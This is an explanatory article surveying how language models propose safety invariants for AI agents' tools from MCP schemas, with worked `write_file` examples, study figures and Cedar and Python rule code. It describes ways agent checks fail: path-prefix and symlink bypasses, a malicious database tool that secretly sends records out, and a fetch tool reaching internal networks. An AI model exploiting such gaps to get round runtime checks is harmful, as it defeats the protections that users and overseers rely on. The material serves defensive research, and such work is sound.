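# Using language models to propose safety invariants for software tools from their schemas, and how reliable the proposed rules are

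## Tools, schemas and safety invariants

A safety invariant is a condition that every permitted use of a software tool must satisfy, whatever the task, such as "never write outside the project directory". Programmers can write such rules by hand, but AI systems now have access to very large collections of tools. *Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) points out that manually describing when each of hundreds or thousands of tools is appropriate takes a lot of work, invites mistakes and soon falls out of step with the software. An alternative is to show a language model a tool's interface and ask it for the rules. The model's answers are usually plausible, but it is harder to establish whether the rules are correct and cover the dangers that matter.

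A *tool* is a function that a program or an AI agent can call, such as `write_file` or `send_email`. An *AI agent* is a language model that calls tools in a loop. In the basic arrangement described in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, an application sends the model a request and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a structured call containing the name of a tool and values for its inputs. The application runs the call and sends back the result, and the model then either answers the user or makes another call. The result of one call can therefore affect which tool the model calls next, which is why *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) locates much of the risk in combinations of tools. A *trace* is the record of the calls in one run, with their arguments and results.

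A *tool schema* is the machine-readable description that the model receives. Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard by which servers offer tools and their schemas to agents. Under its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema with the parameters and their types. It may also contain an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour, which client programs must distrust unless they trust the server. A short definition for a tool that writes files looks like this:

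```json
{
  "name": "write_file",
  "description": "Write text to a file. Replaces any existing file.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path":    { "type": "string" },
      "content": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["path", "content"]
  }
}
```

Suppose a developer, Ana, keeps a website in `/home/ana/site` and asks an agent to change the home page. The agent might call `write_file("/home/ana/site/index.html", "<h1>Hello</h1>")`.

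The schema above is a trimmed version of the one for `write_file`, a tool in the official MCP filesystem server. Anthropic's *Filesystem* (2026), an extension that lets Claude work with files on a user's machine, runs on that server. Glama's *Write File*, an entry in a catalog of MCP servers, reproduces the tool's code. The real tool takes the same two strings, and its description adds that it works only within allowed directories. The input types don't express that limit, because they accept any string as a path. A separate validation step in the code enforces it. According to Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, the allowed directories come from the command that starts the server or from the client that connects to it, so two people can run the same tool, with the same schema, under different limits.

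### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

A *precondition* is what must hold before a call, and a *postcondition* is what must hold after it. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, credit the theory to the computer scientist Tony Hoare in 1969 and its move into everyday software development to Bertrand Meyer in 1992. The usual notation is a triple:

{P} F(x) {Q}

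If the program F runs on an input that satisfies P, its result must satisfy Q. Meyer called the pair a contract, and his approach goes by the name of *design by contract*. The caller has to make sure that P holds, and the function then owes the caller Q. Prasetya and colleagues give the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list. Its precondition is that the list has at least one element. Its postcondition is that the returned value belongs to the list and that no element exceeds it. For `write_file` one might write:

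{`path` leads to a writable place in an existing directory} `write_file(path, content)` {reading `path` returns `content`}

A condition can hold for every correct output and still accept wrong ones. If the postcondition of the maximum-finding function required only that the result belong to the list, a faulty version that returned the smallest element would pass. Prasetya and colleagues call such a condition "partial", and call a condition "full" if it accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one. "A file exists at `path`" is a partial postcondition for `write_file` because an empty file would satisfy it.

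Researchers in automated planning developed a similar pair of ideas. Suresh Babu and Iyer trace them to STRIPS, a 1971 planning system by Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, and to PDDL, a later language that standardised how planners describe actions, states and goals. A planner represents an action by the conditions it requires and the effects it produces, and it builds a plan by finding actions whose effects supply what later actions require. Suresh Babu and Iyer apply this to agents' tools, so that a tool that updates a calendar requires an event identifier and produces an updated event. Current work on agent tools borrows from both programmers' contracts, which are mainly used to check functions, and planners' action models, which are used to choose the next step.

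An *invariant* is a condition that holds before and after every operation. *ToolGate* (2026) combines a precondition, a postcondition and an invariant for a tool that lists files. The precondition is that the current directory exists in a symbolic model of the file system, and the postcondition is that the result matches the directory's contents. The state after the call must also satisfy the invariant.

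In Ana's case, a natural invariant is that no file outside `/home/ana/site` changes while the agent works. For individual calls, this becomes a precondition that `path` must lead to a location inside `/home/ana/site`. The precondition must refer to the location rather than the text of the path, because `/home/ana/site/../.ssh/config` starts with the right characters, but `..` moves up a level and the path leads to Ana's login settings.

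### What software does and what must not happen

People use the word "invariant" for two different kinds of claim. A *behavioural invariant* describes what the software does, such as "This function always returns a sorted list." A *safety invariant* prohibits some use of the software, as in "This tool must never write outside the project directory."

Running the program can refute the claim about sorting. If the function receives the list 3, 1, 2 and returns it unchanged, the claim is false. A thousand sorted outputs would give the claim some support but not prove it, and tools that detect invariants from recorded runs depend on that kind of support.

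If the call `write_file("/etc/hosts", "")` succeeded and emptied a system file, that would not make the rule about the project directory false. It would show that the tool can do what the rule prohibits, which is if anything a reason to have the rule. If the operating system refused the write, the rule would at most be redundant for that file on that machine.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) has a piece of notation that makes the point exact. Let D_T(i, s, s′) hold when the tool T, given input i in state s, can bring about state s′. Someone can impose a precondition Pre on the tool from outside:

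D_T|Pre(i, s, s′) := Pre(i, s) ∧ D_T(i, s, s′)

The restricted tool takes the same inputs and executes in the same way, but fewer transitions are permitted. A behavioural invariant is a claim about every transition in D_T, so a single counterexample disproves it. Pre specifies which of those transitions are acceptable, so observing the tool cannot disprove Pre or reveal what it is, even if the observer sees every transition in D_T.

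A legitimate use that a safety invariant would block can show that the invariant is wrong. If Ana keeps a shared stylesheet in `/home/ana/common` and wants the agent to edit it, the rule is too strict. That fact has to come from Ana or from a record of what she wants.

Doshi and colleagues start from people in this way by adapting System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a technique from safety engineering. The analyst lists everyone the agent affects, asks what each of them values, turns each value into a possible loss, and looks for behaviour that could cause the loss. The analyst then derives a requirement from that behaviour and turns the requirement into a specification that a program can check. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, update events and send email. A user adds an intimate medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals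 the reason in its email to the colleagues, although none of the tools has malfunctioned. The resulting specification is that no email may contain data that is private from its recipient, a rule that testing the email tool alone might never reveal. The rule also has to cover the path of information from the calendar to the email, because neither call looks wrong on its own.

A rule's wording can leave unclear whether it describes a tool's behaviour or restricts what the agent may do. For example, "`write_file` never writes outside the allowed directories" is a behavioural invariant if it describes the official server, and a single write outside those directories would refute it. The server's code, as reproduced by Glama, guards against symbolic links, which are file-system entries that redirect to another location, apparently to prevent such writes. If the sentence is instead a rule for the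 agent, the same write would violate it but not refute it.

"Precondition" also has two meanings: what a tool needs in order to work, and what must be true for a call to be safe. *StateMirror* (2026), a study of coding agents, classifies a proposed call as hallucinated when a condition attached to it is false in the current workspace. An edit to a missing file would qualify, and it fails because the tool needs the file. An edit to Ana's login settings works, but it is the one she should worry about. Studies that score a model on "preconditions" often use the first meaning. In *Contract2Tool*, for instance, the preconditions are items such as the event identifier. A high score there is evidence that the model understands how tools fit together, but not yet that it knows what to prohibit.

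### Three uses of a proposed rule

One use of these rules is as a *test oracle*, which decides whether an observed result counts as a failure. Prasetya and colleagues note that a postcondition can serve as the oracle for any input that an automated testing program generates, so nobody has to work out each right answer beforehand. A safety invariant can serve as the oracle for agents. For example, a tester can let the agent carry out practice tasks on a disposable machine and flag every trace that contains a write outside the project. A rule that is too weak lets failures through. Prasetya and colleagues add that if the precondition is too weak, the test gives the function inputs it was never meant to handle, which produces false bug reports.

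Proposed rules can also be enforced while the agent works, using a *runtime check*, a program that allows or blocks each tool call before it is executed. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that adds the proposed call, without a result, to the trace so far and evaluates the rules on the extended trace. If the call would break a rule, the check blocks it and returns the reason to the agent. Two of the rules for file tools require the agent to read a file or list a directory before writing the file, and to read the file back afterwards.

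A check can enforce the rule about reading first by refusing the write. It cannot enforce the rule about reading back in the same way, because at the moment of the write nothing has gone wrong yet. The agent breaks that rule by never getting round to the second step. He and colleagues put such obligations in a separate class, which they call liveness, and their monitor checks them when the task ends. They also verify the agent's plan in advance, so that a plan which omits the second step fails before any call takes place. Postconditions raise a similar problem of timing. The monitor can compare a result with the postcondition and abort the run, but by then the old file may be gone. (A language model drafted the rules in *SOTERIA* from written policies and tool definitions, and the researchers then corrected and completed them by hand. The rules show what a finished set looks like, and are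 no measure of the model's accuracy.)

The most modest use of the proposed rules is as a list for a human reviewer, who removes bad rules, rewrites vague ones and adds any that the model missed. Suresh Babu and Iyer recommend human review especially for tools that send, delete or share things, because the risk depends on the user's intentions, on permissions and on an organisation's policy. The Model Context Protocol specification also recommends giving users the option to approve calls one at a time, but Doshi and colleagues warn that too many such requests cause habituation and fatigue. A reviewer reads a list of rules only once, or again when the tools change.

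A wrong rule has different consequences in each setting, while a missing rule produces no signal in any of them. On a reviewer's list, a wrong rule wastes a minute. In a test oracle, it may waste an afternoon as someone looks for a fault that doesn't exist. In a runtime check, it causes a *false block*, meaning that the rule refuses a legitimate call, and the agent may get stuck partway through a job.

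### Correct, complete and useful

A behavioural invariant is *correct* if no execution of the software breaks it, while a safety invariant is correct if it blocks only calls that the people responsible for the tool would want blocked.

A set of rules is *complete* if it contains every rule that is needed. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of the constraints that programs place around calls to language models, distinguishes a program's expected contract (the constraints its job requires) from its implemented contract (the constraints its code enforces). Completeness means covering the expected contract, so a model that recovers all of the implemented contract may still miss required constraints that nobody wrote into the code.

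A rule is *useful* if it improves some outcome without unacceptable drawbacks. "The path must be a string" is correct for `write_file` but useless in practice, because ordinary schema validation already enforces it. "Never call `write_file`" prevents every harmful write, but it also prevents the tool from updating Ana's home page.

Studies usually turn correctness and completeness into two ratios. For rules, these are:

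precision = right rules proposed / all rules proposed

recall = needed rules proposed / all needed rules

Suppose a reviewer decides that Ana's file tools need 10 rules. A model proposes 8, of which 6 are on the reviewer's list and 2 are wrong. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. Some studies report a single figure, F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, or 0.67 here.

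Precision and recall can also be measured for alarms. Suppose a runtime check uses the 8 proposed rules, and agents make 1,000 calls, of which 20 are dangerous. The check blocks 30 calls, 15 of them dangerous and 15 legitimate. The precision of the alarms is 15/30, or 50%, and the recall of dangerous calls is 15/20, or 75%. The check also blocks 15 of the 980 legitimate calls, about 1.5%. The alarms can have 50% precision even though the rules have 75%, because a wrong rule about a common operation can fire many times, while a correct rule about a rare one may never fire. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts rules or alarms.

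Recall of rules is also hard to measure because someone must first write the list of needed rules. Suresh Babu and Iyer acknowledge that their reference answers are labels for one benchmark. A search tool, for example, could fairly be described as producing a list of results, a particular identifier, or both. For prohibitions, omissions are a more serious problem than the choice of labels. If the reviewer overlooks a danger, the rule against it is missing from the denominator, and a model that overlooks the same danger can still score 100%.

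## What a schema tells a model about safe use, and what it leaves out

No model can work out every rule a tool needs from its schema alone, because the same schema can serve people who want different things. Suppose a second user, Ben, runs the same file server as Ana, but his agent administers a whole machine, and its job includes editing system files under `/etc`. Ben's agent may rewrite `/etc/hosts`, which sets the addresses for some network names, every week, but if Ana's agent did so, something would have gone badly wrong.

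The general argument has four steps:

1. Two deployments can share a schema and differ in which calls are safe.
2. A model that sees only the schema has the same input in both cases, so it proposes the same rule for both.
3. That rule either blocks a write to `/etc/hosts` or allows it. Blocking it is a false block for Ben, and allowing it leaves Ana exposed.
4. The rule is therefore wrong in at least one of the two deployments.

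This is an underdetermination argument: the evidence fits more than one answer, and nothing in the evidence can decide between them.

Evidence supports step 1 well beyond file paths. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source hosts, the applications and development kits that run a model and forward its tool calls. Seven of them ask the user before an ordinary MCP call, and 32 have no approval step by default. One database server in the official MCP registry offers a tool that deletes a whole database. The server tries to ask the user for confirmation through the host, but if the host can't relay the question, the server deletes the database anyway. A rule requiring separate approval would be redundant on a host that already asks, but it would be the only protection on several popular hosts, even though the schema is the same on all of them. Safety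 can also change from task to task on one machine. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives the example of network access, which is appropriate for a weather lookup but dangerous just after the agent has read private data.

Step 2 holds even though language models are partly random and two runs can produce different rules. Any given rule is as likely for Ana as for Ben, so they would both get the right one only by luck.

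Step 3 has a gap, because a model could write "never write outside the directory that the owner has chosen", which would be correct for both users. This is perhaps the best kind of rule to ask for from a model that has only a schema, since it can recognise that `path` needs a limit and leave the value blank. But the rule blocks nothing until someone fills in the value, and if the model guesses it, the same argument applies to the guess.

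### Can general knowledge fill the gap?

The argument implies that a schema-only rule must be wrong in some cases, but those cases may be rare. A model is trained on a great deal of text about how people use software, so it can base a rule on typical usage. If 95 of every 100 owners want agents kept out of `/etc`, a rule based on typical usage will suit those 95.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a vulnerability in a real MCP server. The affected tool has the description "Convert a webpage to markdown", and its one required input is a web address. The tool accepted addresses inside the server's own network, so an attacker could use it to read pages that outsiders can't normally reach. Nothing in the schema indicates this risk, but it is standard for any tool that fetches an address, and a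 model with ordinary security knowledge could well propose "never fetch private network addresses". That rule is a good default, but it is wrong for a company that installed the tool to convert pages from its own intranet.

A model's general knowledge helps most where owners mostly agree and least with values that vary between them, such as the project directory, the people who may see a calendar entry, or the largest payment an agent may make. For example, there is no typical project directory that the model could use as a default.

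Shi, Fu and colleagues tested SpellSmith, a system that infers a tool's likely risks from its name, description and input schema, then adds a warning to the description. They gave an agent running on GPT-4o 792 malicious requests aimed at tools on 45 vulnerable servers. With no warning, 56.61% of attack attempts succeeded. A generic warning about this family of vulnerabilities reduced that to 21.63%, and the inferred warnings reduced it to 6.69%. But a warning about the *wrong* vulnerability reduced it to 9.89%, only about three percentage points short of the inferred warnings. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the model more cautious, so a fall in attack success is weak evidence that a model has read a schema correctly. Since all 792 requests were malicious, the experiment also didn't measure how many legitimate calls the warnings would have stopped.

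### Where a rule gets its authority

A list of proposed rules usually mixes rules the model drew from the schema with rules it added itself, all worded with equal confidence. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) offers a way to separate them. It reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes or acts as a test oracle, and classifies each by the source of the oracle's authority, meaning what one would cite to defend a pass or fail verdict. The `write_file` examples in this table are illustrations, and the counts show how many studies rely mainly on each source.

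| Source of authority | What one would point to | Example for `write_file` | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A written description of intended behaviour | The path must be a string | 35 |
| Implementation | The current code or its tests | A path outside the allowed directories returns an error | 17 |
| Model | The model's own knowledge | Never overwrite login settings | 17 |
| Person | Criteria that someone supplies for this judgement | Ana wants changes only in her site folder | 7 |
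| Reference | A separate implementation | Another file server gives the same result | 5 |
| Earlier version | The previous release | The update handles this path as before | 2 |
| Implicit signs | A crash or malformed output | The call must not crash the server | 0 |

For schemas, the important boundary is between specification and model. Mughal and Bilal draw it by asking whether the verdict rests on a description of intended behaviour that people can inspect. A docstring or written requirement passes this test regardless of who wrote it, but an instruction such as "write rules for this tool" fails because it doesn't describe what the tool should do.

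The schema supports only part of many safety rules. One example is "read an existing file before overwriting it". The description of `write_file` includes the words "Replaces any existing file", which support the claim that a careless call can destroy something. They don't support the claim that an agent must read the file first, which the model added. For each proposed rule, a reviewer can check which line of the schema supports which part, then take the unsupported parts to the tool's owner.

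Model knowledge may be as accurate as a specification. Mughal and Bilal present their ordering of sources as a conceptual claim about what can be defended, and they didn't measure error rates for each source. They worry that an oracle based only on the model's knowledge can be wrong without any sign of it. The studies they reviewed test software and rarely concern agents' permissions, but the evidence on oracle quality is still discouraging. Only 13 of the 83 studies injected faults to see whether their oracles caught them. Most instead scored their oracles by how closely they resembled existing ones.

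### What each kind of evidence adds

In *Contract2Tool*, Suresh Babu and Iyer measured what a model gains from each extra piece of information about a tool. They built 100 synthetic tools, mostly for calendars, email and files, including some near-duplicates and plausible distractors. Each tool had a reference contract listing the information it requires, the information it produces and a risk label such as low, medium or high. They asked models from the Amazon Nova, Claude and Llama families to infer the contracts, then normalised the answers to a fixed vocabulary.

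The models worked at six levels of evidence. The lowest was the tool's name. The next added its description, and the third added the input and output types, which makes it equivalent to a full tool schema. The fourth added short documentation. The fifth consisted of traces showing the state before and after each call, and the sixth combined documentation with traces. These are the average scores for the four levels without traces:

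| Evidence | Precondition F1 | Effect F1 | Risk accuracy | Exact contract match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Full schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Schema and documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The large jump in preconditions is fairly easy to explain. A tool that needs an event identifier usually lists it as an input, so the schema nearly contains the answer.

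Risk labels matter most for safety, but their accuracy barely improved as the models were given more detail. Adding a description raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.67, and neither the types nor the documentation raised it further, so about one label in three was still wrong with the full schema and documentation. The models may have lacked information that the schema could not have provided, or the reference labels may be debatable, since Suresh Babu and Iyer accept that risk depends on the context of use. Either explanation is a reason to doubt that a more detailed schema would settle what is dangerous. A risk label is also much easier to get right than a rule, because a model can correctly mark `write_file` as high risk without identifying which writes to forbid.

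The inferred effects became slightly less accurate with more evidence. Several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the reference contract required the event identifier that the next tool needs.

This kind of error matters because Suresh Babu and Iyer designed the contracts for a filter that shows an agent only the tools it needs at each step. If the search tool's contract doesn't mention an event identifier, the filter treats the update tool as unable to run and hides it, even though the agent needs it. The researchers tested the filter on 283 steps from correct solutions. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from full schemas, the filter offered the right next tool at 84.1% of the steps, a wrong tool at 8.1%, and no tool at 7.8%. Adding documentation didn't raise the share of right tools above 84.1%. With contracts from Llama 3.3, a weaker model,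 the filter offered the right tool at only 60.4% of the steps.

Traces removed the problem by showing that an identifier was present after the search. With traces, Opus 4.8 wrote contracts that led to the right tool at every step, whether or not it also had documentation. Suresh Babu and Iyer then ran agents on 102 tasks using contracts that the model had inferred from documentation and traces. The agents succeeded on 98.0% of the tasks, compared with 99.0% with the reference contracts and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools.

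The perfect filter score is probably too optimistic for real systems. The traces came mainly from correct solutions in the benchmark, and the filter test also follows correct solutions, so the model had already seen the kind of transition it was tested on. The tools returned mock results, without permission errors or irreversible side effects, and the vocabulary was fixed in advance. Suresh Babu and Iyer point out that real traces may be sparse and omit rare but important behaviour. Traces, like any other observation of a tool, also can't show what the agent must never do with it. The published risk scores go only as far as documentation, so there is no measurement of whether adding traces improved them.

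### How much published schemas contain

The synthetic tools all had a description and complete types. Real schemas are often less detailed, although MCP's optional annotations can provide some safety information. They include four yes-or-no hints about whether the tool is read-only, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool reaches external systems.

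For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) surveyed these hints on 27 July 2026 by contacting the remote servers in the official MCP registry. 4,838 servers returned 98,291 tools, of which 26.0% carried no hints. That share is lowered by a single publisher, which supplied 45.0% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Among the other publishers' tools, 47.2% had none.

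The destruction hint comes closest to a safety rule. Servers set it on 65.8% of tools, but it means nothing on a read-only tool, so Trofimov and Novikov excluded those and found that only 12.9% of all tools had a value that applied. Only 3.1% carried a warning that the tool may destroy something. Excluding the large publisher barely changes these two shares. The census covers only servers that anyone can reach over the network, so it leaves out the many that run as local programs, as Ana's does.

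Yao and colleagues' work suggests that the low share of warnings understates how many tools are destructive. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the same registry and used language models to classify the tools, with people checking a subset. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive annotation nor any confirmation step on the server, although the uncertainty is wide (43% to 88%). Under the MCP specification, a client should treat a tool without annotations as destructive, so a model would be wrong to take a missing hint as a sign of safety.

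Even accurate hints would be too coarse for most invariants. `write_file` should carry the destructive hint on both Ana's machine and Ben's, but the hint doesn't indicate which files can safely be overwritten on each.

Shi, Fu and colleagues sorted the free-text descriptions of 1,856 tools by content. The tools came from 100 MCP servers on GitHub, chosen from the most popular projects. Of the descriptions, 65.19% covered only the tool's basic function, 27.75% included some constraint on use, such as an input requirement, and 7.00% gave security guidance. The descriptions of individual parameters included constraints for 77.21% of tools, but security guidance for only 1.83%. Only 234 of the tools had an output schema, so for most of them a model would have to infer the effects from the description, which *Contract2Tool*'s models had difficulty with even when they had output types. Only 325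 had annotations, a far smaller share than in the census, which shows how much these figures depend on the sample.

A tool's name is poor evidence of what the tool does when thousands of servers might share that name. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, looked for faults in the descriptions of 10,831 MCP servers and found 7,894 cases of repeated tool names, many of them generic ones like `read_file`. They also found 1,137 cases in which the limits of a tool's behaviour were unclear and 773 in which the description omitted side effects. These counts are rough because GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, assigned the labels.

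### When the description is wrong

A description can be false as well as incomplete, and this may lead a model to leave out a rule. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a tool that submits orders to a financial exchange. According to its description, the user must approve each order before it goes through, but the code submits the order at once. A model that trusted the description would have no reason to propose "ask the user before trading", since the tool apparently does so already.

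One study looked for mismatches between descriptions and code in 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Its detector gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tool's description and code, then asks both whether they are consistent and whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, the detector uses a further prompt to decide. It flagged 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of the total, or 11.20% of the 17,030 that had a usable description and code. 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool.

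The detector probably finds a smaller share of mismatches than the reported 97.46%. That figure comes from 400 tools that the researchers labelled by hand, on which 96.00% of the detector's alarms were right. Half of those tools were ones it had flagged, but flagged tools are a small minority of the full collection. Among the 200 unflagged tools in the sample, people found 5 mismatches. If that rate holds for the roughly 15,000 unflagged tools in the collection, the detector missed almost 380 mismatches and found about 83% of the total, and about 13% of the tools are inconsistent. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the published share of inconsistent tools is more likely to be too low than too high.

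Most of the mismatches concern what the tool is for, and the most common type (35.40%) is a description that overstates what the code can do. These overstatements waste an agent's time, but undeclared side effects (24.8%) are more worrying for anyone writing prohibitions. One tool is described only as saving generated code to a file, but it also makes the file executable. Another is described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploads them to an outside service. A rule based on the schema would probably restrict where the first tool saves the file, and a rule for the second might not mention the network.

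Descriptions are even weaker evidence when someone is trying to deceive. Ravindran and Deochake tested their system, ToolGuardian, on 16 tools. Eight were harmless, and the other eight were malicious variants of real tools that kept the original descriptions and visible functions. One of the malicious variants was a database tool that also sent the records it retrieved to a remote address. A judge that reads only the description must give the original and the malicious variant the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. The underdetermination argument applies here too, except that the two cases differ in the tool's code rather than in the owner's wishes.

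Ravindran and Deochake applied one policy as a logic program, as hand-written scoring code, and through a language model, gpt-oss-120b. Given only the tools' descriptions, each version judged eight of the 16 tools correctly. The logic program rejected five of the eight malicious tools and five of the eight harmless ones. The language model rejected no tools, but it attached warnings to five of the malicious ones.

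Ravindran and Deochake then added evidence from system calls and ran the tools against mock services, recording the requests they sent, the data they read and the changes they made. The system compared these effects with the description and noted discrepancies, such as undeclared network access. Accuracy rose to 88% for all three methods, which rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. With only 16 tools, the increase amounts to six more correct decisions. The logic program admitted all eight harmless tools only under restrictions, which counted as a success in the scoring.

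Adding an analysis of the source code lowered the logic program's accuracy to 81%. It caught one more malicious tool but rejected two harmless ones, including a terminal controller that could start programs, execute code and capture the screen. Those abilities are alarming, but an administrator might install a terminal controller because it has them.

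## How a model is asked for rules

The simplest method is to paste a schema into a prompt and ask what an agent should never do with the tool. The answer will probably be a page of sensible advice, but a runtime check can't enforce advice, and a reviewer can't tell where each item came from. Published systems therefore divide the work into steps, typically going from evidence to hazards, then to rules in English, and finally to rules in a formal language, with a reason and a source attached to each rule.

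### From schema to rule

The first step is to gather the schema and any other information about the tool, such as documentation, a written policy or traces. For Ana, the crucial addition is that her project is in `/home/ana/site`. Failed calls are also worth collecting. Suresh Babu and Iyer point out that a failure can suggest a missing precondition.

The prompt should also make clear which tools exist. *AGENTGUARD* (Chen and Cong, 2025) asked GPT-4o for dangerous ways to use a coding agent's tools, and the model invented capabilities the agent lacked, such as a client for logging in to other machines. Telling the model not to hallucinate made no noticeable difference. The model did better when it first had to list the available tools and consider what each could do.

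Next, the model lists hazards, meaning ways in which the tool could cause harm. For `write_file`, it might produce these:

- The agent overwrites a file that has nothing to do with the website.
- The agent replaces a page it hasn't read, and Ana loses work.
- The agent writes a script that another program later runs.
- The agent copies private text into a page, and the website publishes it.

A hazard becomes a rule when someone states what must be true of every call to prevent the harm. For example, the danger to unrelated files becomes the rule "every write must land inside the project directory". It is harder to write a rule for private text because you can't tell from a single call where the text came from, as with the calendar agent's email.

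With its reason and sources attached, the rule about the project directory might look like this:

```yaml
rule: Every write must land inside the project directory.
hazard: The agent overwrites a file unrelated to the website.
project_directory: /home/ana/site
reason: A write replaces the old file, so the damage may be permanent.
sources:
  writes_replace_files: tool description
  which_directory: Ana
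  writes_need_a_limit: the model's general knowledge
```

Only the third source is a judgement, so it deserves most of a reviewer's attention.

The last step is to express the rule in a language that a program can evaluate. A fixed language excludes conditions like "be careful with important files", and a parser can reject a rule that mentions a nonexistent tool or argument. Suresh Babu and Iyer's pipeline marks answers outside its fixed vocabulary as invalid. A designer can also restrict the model to a closed list of rule types, or take a majority vote over several attempts.

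### When the English is right and the code is wrong

An obvious translation of Ana's rule compares text:

```python
def allow_write(path):
    return path.startswith("/home/ana/site")
```

The English rule is fine and the code looks faithful to it, but the code allows several kinds of write outside the project. Suppose Ana also has an old copy of the site in `/home/ana/site-old`, and `/home/ana/site/backup` is a symbolic link to a separate disk at `/mnt/backup`. A better check finds out where the path really leads and only then compares it with the project directory:

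```python
from os.path import realpath, commonpath

ROOT = realpath("/home/ana/site")

def allow_write(path):
    target = realpath(path)                    # follow ".." and links
    return commonpath([ROOT, target]) == ROOT  # compare whole folder names
```

The two versions give different answers on three of these four paths:

| Path in the call | Where the write lands | Text check | Resolved check |
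|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/site/index.html` | The home page | Allows | Allows |
| `/home/ana/site/../.ssh/config` | Ana's login settings | Allows | Blocks |
| `/home/ana/site-old/index.html` | The old copy | Allows | Blocks |
| `/home/ana/site/backup/index.html` | The backup disk | Allows | Blocks |

The check has to consult the file system, because the text of a path doesn't show which folders are links. If a program only deletes each `..` and the folder name before it, `/home/ana/site/backup/../notes.txt` becomes `/home/ana/site/notes.txt`. But the operating system follows the `backup` link first, so it writes to `/mnt/notes.txt`.

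The official MCP filesystem server once had both of the subtler faults. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that older versions could give access to files outside the allowed directories if their paths began with the same text as an allowed directory, as `site-old` does. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) records a similar fault involving symbolic links inside allowed directories. Both entries rate the severity as high, and the developers fixed the faults in releases dated July 2025. Until then, the behavioural invariant that the server never touches files outside its allowed directories was false.

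Even with the resolved check, another program could replace a folder with a link after the check approves a path and before the tool writes to it. The Go Blog, from the developers of the Go programming language, warns of this race and introduces functions in Go 1.24 that open a file safely within a given location. A separate runtime check can't prevent the race alone, because the tool, not the check, opens the file. The check must also interpret paths as the tool does. If it starts in a different folder from the server, the path `index.html` will refer to different files for the check and the tool.

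All of these versions are valid code, so a syntax checker would accept them, but testing them on the paths in the table would reveal the faulty one.

### Starting from the tools

Chen and Cong's AgentGuard comes closest of the designs compared here to working from tools alone. It prompts the agent's own model for sequences of tool calls that would violate general security principles, especially those made of individually harmless tools. The model then writes a test for each sequence and runs it in a controlled environment. For example, a test might write to a restricted directory and check whether a file there has changed. If the violation occurs, the model writes a constraint, and the system repeats the test to see whether the constraint prevents the violation.

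For the constraints, Chen and Cong used SELinux, a Linux security system that labels every process and file and decides access by those labels. A typical constraint would prevent the agent's process from writing to files labelled `sensitive_t`. GPT-4o tended to use that label as if it already existed, apparently because the prompt mentioned "sensitive files". Chen and Cong asked it for commands to create and assign the missing labels, but it got the commands wrong, and they could apply very few of the many rules it generated.

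The AgentGuard experiment used one model and one coding agent and was published in February 2025, so current models may well write better SELinux rules. A stronger model wouldn't fix a weakness in the design, though. AgentGuard repeats only the harmful tests, so a constraint that stopped the agent from writing any file at all would pass.

### Starting from a written policy

A written policy gives the model evidence about what people want, so the model's task is to translate the policy into rules. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate an agent's instructions, MCP tool definitions and policy documents into Cedar, Amazon Web Services' open-source language for access rules. A program first turns the tool definitions into a list of valid actions and argument types, and Gemini 3 Pro writes rules that refer to them. Cedar's analyser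 checks for syntax errors, unknown actions or arguments, contradictions, and rules that can never have an effect. The model gets up to three more attempts to fix any problems the analyser finds. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the policy.

One of the resulting rules, trimmed here, limits how many medical records an agent can request at once:

```
@source("policy.md§3.4")
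@description("Retrieve only what's needed")
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
  action == Action::"ToolCall::get_observation" &&
  context.input._count > 50
};
```

The source tag makes the rule easy to trace, but the policy it names supports only the rule's purpose, not the limit of 50. According to a comment in the rule file, that limit is a heuristic, chosen because legitimate queries in the recorded runs are typically for 10 records or fewer.

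Cedar's analyser can't detect a badly chosen number or Ana's faulty path check. Cedar can compare a path with a text pattern but can't follow links, so a rule based on the pattern `/home/ana/site*` would be wrong even though it is well formed and free of contradictions. A separate program would have to resolve the path first and pass the result to Cedar.

Many of the medical rules depend on outside programs in this way. One rule forbids the agent from marking an order as urgent unless the user asked for urgency, which a program checks by searching the messages for words such as "urgent" and "asap". The program would presumably count "this isn't urgent" as a request for urgency. The analyser examines only the Cedar rule, which reads the program's yes-or-no output.

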